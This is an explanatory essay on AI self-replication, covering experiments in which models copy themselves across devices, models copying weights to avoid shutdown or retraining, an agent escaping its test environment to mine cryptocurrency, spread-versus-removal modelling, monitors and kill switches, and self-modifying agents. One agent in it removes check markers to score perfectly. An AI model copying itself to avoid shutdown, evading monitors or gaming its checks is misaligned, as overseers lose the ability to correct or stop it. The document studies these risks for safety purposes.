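The last test combined the stages. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, had to spread a model with 8 billion parameters across eight emulated Android devices behind a firewall. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, or 39 of 40 devices overall. If each device had a 97.5% chance of success, about one trial in five would miss at least one device.

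Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that the researchers had left the devices accessible without a password and therefore treat the results as an upper bound. GLM-5.2, which is far too large for a television box, ran elsewhere throughout and left a much less capable model on the devices. Zhou and Freeman describe GLM-5.2 as capable of end-to-end replication in their simplified tests, but by the Fudan definition it didn't replicate itself. They acknowledge, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

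For an AI to replicate on this kind of hardware, a model would have to install a copy of itself. That model must be small enough for the devices and good enough to do the whole job, and no model in the study was both. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

Saxton's own experiment illustrates how limited a very small model can be. He put a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on the cheap computer that controls his lights and gave it three rules and a list of three permitted devices. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This is an anecdote from one evening, and a 9-billion-parameter model is far better, but a replicating agent would have to avoid mistakes like this over a long series of steps.

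Zhou and Freeman predict that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability at this task by the end of 2026, and that small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. The Palisade results fit the trend. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in 25 runs where it didn't refuse, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so in 13% of its runs. But the forecast concerns the same simplified tests. If it comes true, a small model will be able to spread among devices that allow it access, but breaking into other devices would still be a separate problem.

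### How much the easy targets matter

Some security experts doubt that any of this is an immediate threat. One of them, Watkins, told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that replicating a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". Sending hundreds of gigabytes of weights would produce a lot of suspicious traffic on a monitored network, and he thinks a model as powerful as Mythos can't feasibly copy itself at present.

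He is probably right about Mythos, which would also have to get its weights away from Anthropic first. The objection applies less to smaller models. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters is about 4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a downloaded film, and nobody monitors network traffic in most households.

Whether easy targets undermine the results depends on which machines an agent would use. Servers with powerful processors are relatively scarce, and their owners have good reason to protect them, so an experiment that removes the defences leaves out much of the difficulty. But Kimwolf took control of 2 million cheap household devices, so a test that leaves such devices undefended may be fairly realistic. These devices lack memory and speed, which is the problem Anthropic's study addressed. For now, the machines that are easy to break into can barely run a good model,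 so an agent would have to either accept that limit or break into a better-protected server.

The experiments also differ in how much the agent had to search for targets. In the Palisade runs, the prompt named the target. The Toronto worm had to find its own, but every machine it could find was vulnerable. On the internet, most of the machines an agent tried would presumably be useless to it, and trying them would slow it down even if it usually succeeded on the rest.

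### Whether an AI would copy itself unasked

In all the results so far, somebody had told the system to spread. There is less evidence about whether systems spread without being told to, and most of it comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke that behaviour.

Pan and colleagues tried three harder scenarios after their main experiment and report at least one successful case in each. One tested whether the system could copy itself to a machine with missing software, too little storage or restricted network access. In another, they told the system to avoid being shut down, and it copied itself, which shows that it could think of a way to obey. Only the third scenario gives evidence about whether the system would copy itself without being told to. While working on an unrelated task, the system came across a sign that people intended to shut it down, and in some runs it copied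 itself.

*Self replication AI already can do it*, a forum post about the experiment, quotes the notice that the researchers had planted in a system file. The notice began by saying that the old version would be permanently shut down "due to the self-replication risk of the current AI system". This wording seems a serious weakness in the experiment, because a language model continues from the text it is given, and the notice mentioned both the threat and a way to escape it. A notice that mentioned only the shutdown would have been a better test.

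In another experiment, cited by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model then had an opportunity to copy its weights out, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This is good evidence that a model's circumstances can greatly affect whether it tries to copy itself, and it suggests that this model almost never tried without such a reason.

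Researchers have disagreed about what keeps AI systems from escaping human control and replicating. In 2025, AISI suggested that the main barrier to escape might be models' capabilities rather than their motivations. In 2026, Air and colleagues thought that current systems may not yet have a persistent motivation to replicate. The later view fits better with what has happened since, because capabilities have risen a great deal and no one has reported that the agents that broke into real companies' systems in July 2026 tried to install themselves there. But most of those agents ran on closed models whose weights they could not easily have reached, so this is weak evidence about what they would have done if they had been able to copy themselves.

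Air and colleagues also give a reason why this could change. Developers are training models to work on longer tasks with less supervision, and an agent is more likely to finish a long task if nobody shuts it down. It could therefore copy itself as a backup, even if it did not value its own survival.

Headlines about AI and self-replication sometimes describe an AI releasing self-replicating software rather than copying itself. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports on the experiment in which three copies of Claude sabotaged one another over a shared piece of software. The behaviour was unprompted, which is worrying, but the malware was an ordinary program that an agent had written. The agent's weights stayed where they were, and an administrator who shut down the agent would still have had to find and remove the program.

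## Whether a spreading AI could be stopped

People can stop an AI that has spread to many machines if they remove copies faster than new ones appear. They don't have to find every copy on the same day, just as doctors can end a measles outbreak without curing every patient at once.

### Copying against removal

Suppose that each copy makes new copies at an average rate of b per day, and that people remove copies at a rate of d per day, so the average copy lasts 1/d days. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t days is:

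N(t) = N₀e^((b−d)t)

The population grows if b is larger than d and shrinks if d is larger than b.

If the copies double every three days and nobody removes any, one copy becomes about 1,000 in 30 days and about a million in 60. At that rate, each copy makes an average of (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23, new copies per day, which is one every 4.3 days. The population therefore shrinks if the average copy lasts less than about 4.3 days. If copies last three days on average, 1,000 of them fall to about 46 in a month. If they last ten days, the population keeps growing, but one copy becomes about 2,600 in 60 days instead of a million.

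An AI can also die out by chance while it has few copies. With ten-day lifetimes, a single copy has about a 43% chance (d/b) of eventually leaving no copies, because somebody may remove it before it has made any others. With ten copies, the chance that all their lines die out is about 1 in 4,000. Early removal therefore does far more to stop the spread than the same effort a month later.

A small share of long-lived copies can account for most of the average lifetime. Suppose 90% of copies land on well-run company machines and last one day, while 10% land on neglected machines and last 100 days. The average is about 11 days, so the population grows. Even if the companies removed their copies instantly, the average would still be 10 days.

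The number of copies is also limited because the AI can run only on certain machines. As more of these K machines are occupied, copies more often try machines that already have one. In a simple version of this model, N copies make bN(1 − N/K) new ones per day, and the population levels off at K(1 − d/b). With 10,000 suitable machines and ten-day lifetimes, that is about 5,700 copies. Deleting a copy leaves its machine open to reinfection unless the owner also repairs the flaw that let the AI in. Repairs have a more lasting effect than deletion because they lower K.

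### Fifty-three minutes or several days

Estimates of how fast an AI might multiply vary widely. The fastest estimate comes from a public simulator that Palisade Research built from the results of its break-in experiment. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulated Claude Opus agents produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which means the number of copies doubled about every 53 minutes.

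Palisade calls this an upper limit, and its assumptions are generous to the AI:

- the supply of targets never runs out;
- every target is as weakly defended as the ones in the laboratory;
- the agents do not have to search for machines with powerful enough processors;
- the success rates and copying times from the experiment hold throughout the chain.

Sixteen 45-minute rounds would also produce about that total if every copy succeeded 81% of the time and nobody removed any. But 81% was Opus 4.6's success rate when installing a Qwen model. Qwen itself succeeded only 19% of the time, and at that rate the same 16 rounds would produce about 16 copies.

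The assumption of unlimited targets also fails quickly. At the simulator's rate, another twelve hours would bring the total to 169 million copies. The Qwen model ran on two H100 processors, so this many copies would need about 340 million H100s, presumably far more than exist.

Zhou and Freeman, who studied small models on household devices at Anthropic, expect much slower growth, with a doubling time of days. They still think such an AI would be hard to shut down, because there would be no central point to switch off. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, doubts that their experiments support the warning at all. He objects that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target machines needed no password (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). He is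 right that this makes the tests weak evidence about speed, because an AI that had to find a way into each device would copy itself more slowly.

At the simulator's speed, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about 76 minutes to make the population shrink. If the population doubled every three days, they would have 4.3 days. Even that may be too little time for companies. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, in which the median time to detect an intrusion was ten days.

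But that figure comes from ordinary intrusions, and an AI that copies itself does some conspicuous things. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual processor use, new programs for running models, and network scanning. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared test environments like Palisade's to "soft jelly" and said that even a medium level of monitoring might make the results look far less scary.

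Air and colleagues are less confident. Their agents moved the weights in several different ways and set up each copy differently, so defenders could not look for one fixed pattern. Companies that work with AI also move large models and start new model servers every day. A 119-gigabyte transfer would stand out at a dentist's office but not at a company that trains models, which is also much more likely to have the processors a large model needs.

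### Switching it off before it spreads

The easiest time to stop an AI is while it still runs on its developer's machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for an AI monitor that reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

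A response within 30 minutes would be fast enough even for Palisade's simulator, but it works only on computers that OpenAI controls. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) covers what could happen once an AI is running on other computers. Air and colleagues credit it with defining autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. METR thought it would be impractical to shut down agents running on hidden clusters of computers, although it gave the scenario lower priority than other work.

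*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar threat, in which the copies keep running after the agent's task has ended and no single party has the authority to shut them all down. Organisations can reduce the risk beforehand by capping the number of copies an agent may start, the computing it may use and the total it may spend. But a spending cap helps only while the agent is spending its owner's money.

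Acquiring computing power honestly would be expensive at scale. Air and colleagues put the rent of an A100, a processor that can run one of their smaller Qwen models, at $1 to $2 an hour. Renting one for each of 10,000 copies would therefore cost between $88 million and $175 million a year. An agent with no bank account would have trouble paying that, though one that is good at crime perhaps could.

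If the AI could pay for processors, its copies would be hard to find. The company renting them out would see a customer using them for AI, as most of its customers do. Finding one group of copies would not necessarily lead investigators to the next, which might be in another country. Palisade's longest chain of copies crossed four countries, and The Decoder reports that the team thought shutting down such an agent would be a "jurisdictional nightmare".

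Since METR described the threat, models in experiments from 2025 and 2026 have completed whole copying sequences that earlier ones could not. Over roughly the same period, leading companies reduced the role of replication in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication among the thresholds that would trigger stricter safeguards. A 2024 revision made it only a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer holds up its release.

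A later METR report, from May 2026, is about a more confined danger, in which AI models start unauthorised copies inside the companies that develop them. Robert Wiblin, discussing the report on his podcast, says models might do this because companies train them to be very aggressive about solving the problems they are given. The company could switch off the computers running these copies if it noticed the copies. But they would also be close to the leading models' weights, which an agent elsewhere would have to steal.

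### What happened to Conficker

No AI has spread across the internet by itself, so the best measurements of how well spreading software can be removed come from ordinary worms. Security researchers first detected Conficker, one of the largest, in November 2008. It entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. A new version also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords, and the worm disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs.

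Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 web addresses that the worm generated by a formula. The attackers needed to register only one of them to send new instructions, while defenders had to block all 250. In early 2009, Microsoft and a group of other organisations began blocking the addresses and ran their own servers at many of them. In March they made two small mistakes, which let the attackers update some of the machines to a new version of the worm. This version generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between machines. In April the attackers used it to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought the software. But the defenders mostly cut the attackers off.

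Defenders took over the internet addresses that the Conficker worm checked for instructions, but this did not remove the worm from infected machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked infections in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014, using records from the defenders' servers. In most countries, the number of infected machines kept rising until around the end of 2010, because the worm could copy itself without new instructions. Asghari and colleagues think the number stopped rising when the worm ran out of vulnerable machines. Six years after the takeover, nearly a million machines were still infected.

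The researchers could not count the infected machines directly, because one computer can appear under several internet addresses in a week. They used the average number of addresses seen per hour, which understates the total but should still show how quickly it changes. For each country, they then fitted a curve in which infections grow toward a ceiling and afterwards fall by a constant percentage each week. The median decline across countries was about 0.9% a week, or about 37% a year. At that rate, it would take about 30 years to get from a million infected machines to one.

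In the growth model, 0.009 is the difference between the rates of removal and new infection. It does not measure how long a single infection lasted, because some machines caught the worm again after their owners cleaned them. Two North American internet providers told the researchers about customers whose machines were reinfected and others who repeatedly ignored warnings.

Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that infections grew more slowly, peaked lower or were removed faster in countries with these centres. After they allowed for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, differences in technological development and unlicensed software use explained 78% of the variation in peak infection. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates. In many countries,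 infections fell more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions that the worm could infect, so the owners of infected machines were apparently slower than average to replace them.

Removal might go better in an emergency than it did with Conficker. Internet providers had to pay to help their customers, and some may have decided that a worm without a controller was not worth the expense. They would presumably try harder if the infected machines were attacking hospitals. But an AI that was still active might work against the clean-up, which nobody did with Conficker because its makers had abandoned it.

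### How an AI differs from an ordinary worm

An AI that carries its own weights is far larger than a worm like Conficker. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment is about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. A 4-gigabyte model would take under half an hour but would be much less capable.

The computing it needs is an even bigger obstacle. An ordinary office computer could run Conficker without its owner noticing much. The 119-gigabyte model needs two H100 processors, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, so an intruder that occupied them for a year would use between $44,000 and $70,000 worth of computing time. Their owner has a strong reason to ask why they are busy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that very little computing infrastructure in the world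 can host the smartest current models. He thinks this makes an AI takeover of the internet unlikely anytime soon.

Agents like OpenClaw avoid both problems by copying only their text files. *Personality self-replicators* puts the size of these files at around 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of the size of Palisade's largest model. But the agents still depend on whoever operates the model they run on.

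A spreading AI therefore faces a trade-off between being easy to copy and being hard to switch off. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, makes a similar point in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). A traditional botnet, a network of hijacked devices, costs its owner little to run, but attackers who use AI depend on either a commercial model, whose provider can watch and stop them, or computing power for an open one. Lee calls this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

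An AI that steals its computing power is less constrained, and the constraints will weaken further as small models improve. If Zhou and Freeman are right about household devices, an AI could eventually use machines whose owners would not notice the loss, such as home routers, which get much less attention than rented H100s.

An AI could also be harder to remove than Conficker, because it might find another way into a machine after the owner fixed the first flaw. Clark quotes the Toronto researchers as saying that when a machine resisted one copy of their AI worm, other copies tried different approaches until one succeeded. The researchers also say the worm had no single point of control that defenders could take offline.

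Clark suggests that people may need to release their own AI agents to act against such programs, as white blood cells do against infections. This could raise the removal rate on machines that nobody looks after. But the defending agents would also enter machines without their owners' permission, and a mistake in one agent could spread as widely as the program it was meant to remove.

### Whether it could last without dealing with people

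An agent that never deals with people might still fail eventually, because people run everything it needs. Cloud companies want payment and often identification, and even capable models have had trouble forging identity documents and paying for a phone number. People also have to staff power stations and replace broken fans.

An agent can avoid these requirements by using machines that other people pay for. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told Ortutay that an AI on outside hardware could either pay for its computing or run where "the people who are paying just don't know that you're there". Conficker survived the second way. It had no income, identification or repair staff, but the owners of the infected machines paid for the electricity and repaired the machines when they broke.

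An agent might earn money without customers. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which Chinese researchers said that an experimental AI agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining pays whoever does the computing and does not involve persuading anyone. Freelance work would require the agent to talk to clients, although *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?*, a forum discussion, suggests that an AI doing such work legitimately would be harder to detect than a criminal one.

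However, an AI that runs on other people's machines depends on the owners. If it takes too much of a computer's capacity, it gives the owner a reason to wipe the machine. It also needs people to keep buying machines it can use. The computers that the Conficker worm could infect gradually disappeared as people replaced them, and the worm had no way to prevent this.

Conficker's survival therefore shows that a program can last for years while people maintain the machines it runs on, but not that it could survive without those people. An agent independent of humanity would have to manufacture processors and keep power stations running without human engineers, and none of the experiments on self-replication tested anything like that.

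People could in principle stop a spreading AI by cutting off the power or the network it depends on, but they depend on the same systems. In a November 2025 report for RAND, a research organisation, Michael Vermeer considered extreme responses to a catastrophic loss of control, including shutting down the internet, releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, and using a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to damage electronics. He found serious limitations and risks in all of them. The explosion's effect on an AI is highly uncertain because some equipment is shielded, while the damage to essential services and the risk of nuclear war would be severe. Shutting down the internet would be very difficult, both technically and practically, partly because no single switch controls it.

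Shutting off one building or one customer's account is far less disruptive than a wider shutdown, but somebody has to know which one the agent is using. An agent spread thinly across machines that people need has some protection, because turning those machines off would disrupt the people who rely on them.

### Why many security experts worry more about criminals

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Many security professionals disagreed. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". Numa Dhamani, of iVerify, said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it is made up of so many different networks and technologies.

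They are probably right about the whole internet, but an AI could do great harm without taking over most of it. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that to have a global effect, agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. In 2024, a faulty update from one company grounded flights.

Jeff Watkins, the consultant who doubted that a model like Mythos could copy itself, told Live Science that the more realistic near-term danger is people using agents to speed up familiar attacks. He considers self-replication less urgent for now than ransomware, stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws. There is good evidence that attackers already use agents this way. Sabin reports that researchers at Google and Anthropic described several cases of criminals and government hackers using groups of agents to automate attacks. Some of those attackers switched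 to open models when Claude's safeguards hindered them.

This order of priorities is reasonable, but the two dangers overlap. A criminal could release an AI that copies itself, and its growth would then depend on how fast copies were made and removed, just as if it had escaped.

Investigators can look for a human attacker if they can tell that one exists. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to work out who was responsible. A government that blamed another country for an attack by an AI agent acting alone might retaliate against innocent people.

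Catching the attacker might not stop the copies. In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested members of the group that had sold fake antivirus software through the Conficker worm. By then the worm could keep running without them, and it was still on nearly a million machines years later.

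## What changes when an AI can rewrite itself

The Conficker worm changed only when its makers sent it a new version. An AI agent can write its own changes, so a copy that defenders find after a year may behave quite differently from the original. How much this adds to the danger depends on what the agent can change and whether its goals stay the same as it does so.

### Four things an agent can change

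An agent's notes and instructions are the easiest parts of it to change. Most harnesses let an agent save text that it will read again later, such as a reminder that a certain server is slow on Mondays. Adding a line takes almost no effort, and an agent can do it even if its model runs on a company's servers. The weights stay the same, but the new text may change how the model uses its abilities.

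Changing the harness is ordinary programming. An agent might write itself a better search tool or remove a spending cap. Such edits are cheap to make, but testing whether they helped can be expensive. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), testing one version of an agent on 60 difficult programming tasks cost about $350, although testing with a cheaper model on 60 simpler tasks cost about $5. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes a system called Live-SWE-Agent that makes such changes in the middle of a job, rewriting its own tools while it repairs software.

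Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes the weights. The agent needs access to the weights and much more memory than inference takes. With a common method, a model with 7 billion parameters that runs in about 14 gigabytes needs over 100 gigabytes for fine-tuning, though methods that train only a small set of added numbers need less. Fine-tuning can alter any of the model's behaviors, including ones unrelated to the new examples.

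Training a successor from scratch takes the most computing. It can also change everything about the model, because the new one doesn't have to share any weights with the old one. Zhang and colleagues say their system could in principle rewrite its own training program, but they left this out because it would take too much computing.

An agent might also change how it chooses its changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats this as a separate source of risk. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system in which the part that proposes edits can also edit itself, so a mistake in that part can affect every later edit.

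### Whether an agent would keep its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) makes a well-known argument that a capable agent would protect its goals from its own edits. This is one of several "drives" that Omohundro expected in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone counteracted them. Suppose an agent's goal is to look after books, and it considers a change that would make it burn them. It judges the change by its current goal, foresees that it would burn books, and rejects the change.

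Omohundro allowed for three exceptions in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent might have an odd goal that refers to itself, such as that its stored goal should be blank. It might delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of storage if it never expects to need that part. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to scare them out of attacking.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it depends on how the agent scores the future. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every outcome the maximum score.

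Suppose the agent has 100 games left. If it keeps its goal, it will win 60 of them. If it switches to the new goal, it will have no reason to play well and will win only 5, but all 100 games will count as perfect under the new goal.

| How the agent scores the future | Keep the goal | Switch | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have at the time | 60 | 100 | Switches |
| By its present goal, assuming it will play as it does now | 60 | 60 | Either |
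| By its present goal, predicting how it will really play | 60 | 5 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues call the first kind of agent hedonistic. After the switch it might care only about staying in operation, and they warn that it could be hard to stop. They call the second kind ignorant, because it does not realise that changing itself will affect what it does later. It has no reason to make the switch or to avoid it, so it may ruin its play by accident. The third kind, which they call realistic, never makes a change that is harmful by the standard of its original goal, even if it can make any change at any time. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion about an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues extended this result to agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

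This result is reassuring only if the original goal was good. If the designers made a mistake in the goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The result also covers only changes to the agent itself. The chess agent could keep its goal and still tamper with the program that reports who won.

The proof also assumes that the agent always picks the best option. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) dropped this assumption and found that small errors of choice can then grow exponentially. This happens because their agents, like most in this kind of theory, care less about the distant future. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 point per step and values each step 10% less than the one before. An endless future is then worth at most 10 points to it, and everything after the 66th step is worth less than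 0.01. An agent whose choices can be off by 0.01 might therefore accept a change that leaves it earning nothing after step 66, even if people still rely on it then.

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong degree of patience. For these agents, being able to modify themselves does not increase the worst possible loss. The exponential growth is also a worst case, and they don't expect every imperfect agent to do so badly. But they assume that nobody can correct the agent, which fairly describes a no-dialogue agent loose on the internet.

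### Whether an agent could keep its goals

An agent that tries to preserve its goals still has to work out which changes would preserve them. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict solution called the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would serve its current goal.

Nobody can supply such proofs for a realistic AI system. Zhang and colleagues use the example of giving a programming agent a tool that runs tests. A tool designed for one kind of agent may confuse another, so even this seemingly obvious improvement may not help. Whether it does depends on how the model was trained, and the only practical way to find out is to try it.

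Even in an idealised setting, an agent that acts only on what it can prove faces a problem that LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the agent plans to build a successor that works the same way and uses the same rules of proof. It can't check in advance everything the successor will prove, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. Because the two share the same rules, the agent would have to prove that its own rules never lead to a false conclusion. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot do so. The agent could prove this about a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

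Today's agents don't demand proof before they act, so a more basic problem matters more for them. An agent that fine-tunes itself can't preserve its goal by leaving one line of code alone, because its tendencies come from all of its billions of weights together. A thermostat's target temperature, by contrast, is a single number that anyone can read. Omohundro thought that early systems might have goals "buried" in an algorithm, and that they would work out what these were and write them down clearly. A language model could write down an account of its goals, but the account may be wrong, as Mythos 5's answers about its own behaviour were.

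A language-model agent may also have a goal written in its prompt, and it can copy that goal word for word into each new version, but later versions may still not act on it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal well, even under pressure to pursue something else. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. A self-modifying agent regularly reads records left by its earlier versions, so it could inherit drift in the same way.

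Undoing a change may not restore the agent's old behaviour. Suppose an agent rewrites its description of itself to be bolder, works that way for a month and then puts back the old description. The notes it wrote during that month are still there. *Layered Mutability* (2026) proposes a ratio to measure how much of the behaviour change remains, where 0 means that restoring the old description brings back the old behaviour completely and 1 means that it makes no difference.

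### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, starts with one simple programming agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and a separate model reads a record of that agent's failures and suggests an improvement. The agent then writes the improvement into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive and may be picked in later rounds. The weights of the underlying model never change.

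The system ran for 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks. On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, the original agent solved 20.0% of tasks and the best new one solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might have suggested many of the improvements, such as replacing one passage in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, or making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

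Some evidence suggests that the agents also became better at improving themselves. When the original agent wrote all the edits, the best version reached only 39.0% on SWE-bench. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the agents that score best are not always the ones that can go on to improve the most.

The gains also depended on which model the agent used. When Zhang and colleagues moved the best SWE-bench agent to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent on the same model. After a similar move, the best Polyglot agent scored 36.8%, barely above the original agent's 35.6%. People also decided what counted as an improvement, since the system could not change its tests or the rules for choosing which agents to develop further.

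In a separate experiment, the agents had to fix a fault of their own. The model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool, and reported the results, when it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever it used a tool, and a hidden program looked for imitations of these markers in the model's text. One version of the agent reduced the fault honestly and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two edits in its line of descent, though it still had the fault. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the hidden program could no longer detect the fault.

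Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, and found that it happened more often when the agents could see the checking program. It's unclear whether the agent was trying to defeat the check. The edit replaced the markers with a tidier way of storing the same information, which could have been routine cleanup. Like Ofria's digital organisms, the new version may have beaten its test without planning to. But anyone who judged it by its score would have chosen it over the version that had made real progress.

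Self-modification can also make an agent more reliable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such systems could improve their own safeguards if their tests rewarded this. But someone would have to write those tests, and an agent with no operator would have only the tests it wrote itself.

### How agents change as they learn

*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports no sign of harmful behaviour in the agents it produced. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked specifically for losses of safety. They call self-modification that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution", and they tested four routes to it: further training, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps in which an agent does its work).

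Models that trained on tasks they had set themselves became steadily less safe, although the tasks contained nothing harmful. An agent that trained itself to use a computer lost its habit of avoiding fraudulent websites. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that this agent completed the unsafe action in 55.3% of risky tasks, up from 39.5%.

Memory greatly changed one programming agent's behavior even though its weights stayed the same. The agent spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and saving the strategies that worked. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

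Memory could also change an agent's behavior suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 50 and badly by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

In one test of tools, agents wrote a tool for an ordinary task and could then reuse it where security mattered. On average, they did something unsafe in 65.5% of cases. In the other test, they had to decide whether to adopt software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code. The model that refused most often rejected only about 7% of this software.

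The workflow result is the strangest, because the new workflow looked harmless. A program tried to improve how an agent solved programming problems, and it settled on having the agent make three independent attempts and then choose the best answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. A simple calculation suggests why. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the agent picks a refusal only when it has nothing else, it will refuse only when all three attempts do:

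0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the measured figure. Shao and colleagues similarly attribute this to the final step, which favoured more detailed answers even when they were more harmful.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the programming agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Many of these figures measure how an agent responds to harmful requests, so a fall in refusals is weak evidence about an agent that never talks to people and receives no requests. The fraudulent websites, unsafe tools and refunds are more relevant, because in those cases the agent went wrong while doing ordinary work. An agent with no customers to rate it could still learn an equally bad lesson from any sign of success, such as finishing a task faster after skipping a check.

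Later studies have mostly confirmed that memory can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models notes from harmless tasks only, and all seven then carried out harmful instructions more often. On one set of browser tasks, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37% to 51%. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, and the rate was 38%. They think the notes do harm because they record how to complete tasks and rarely when to stop. Adding notes about refusals made the agents safer, but also made them refuse some harmless tasks.

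Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that save procedures as reusable "skills". They ran 21 combinations of agents and learning methods through a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, then erased everything except the saved skills and set three new harmless tasks. In 15 of the combinations, the saved skills led the agent to do harm in the new tasks. Nine of the 21 tasks in each series were deliberately malicious, so the experiment shows that harm can persist after the malicious tasks have ended, but it doesn't measure how often harm would arise in normal use. A filter that examined skills when the agent saved and retrieved them cut the rate of harm in the new tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%.

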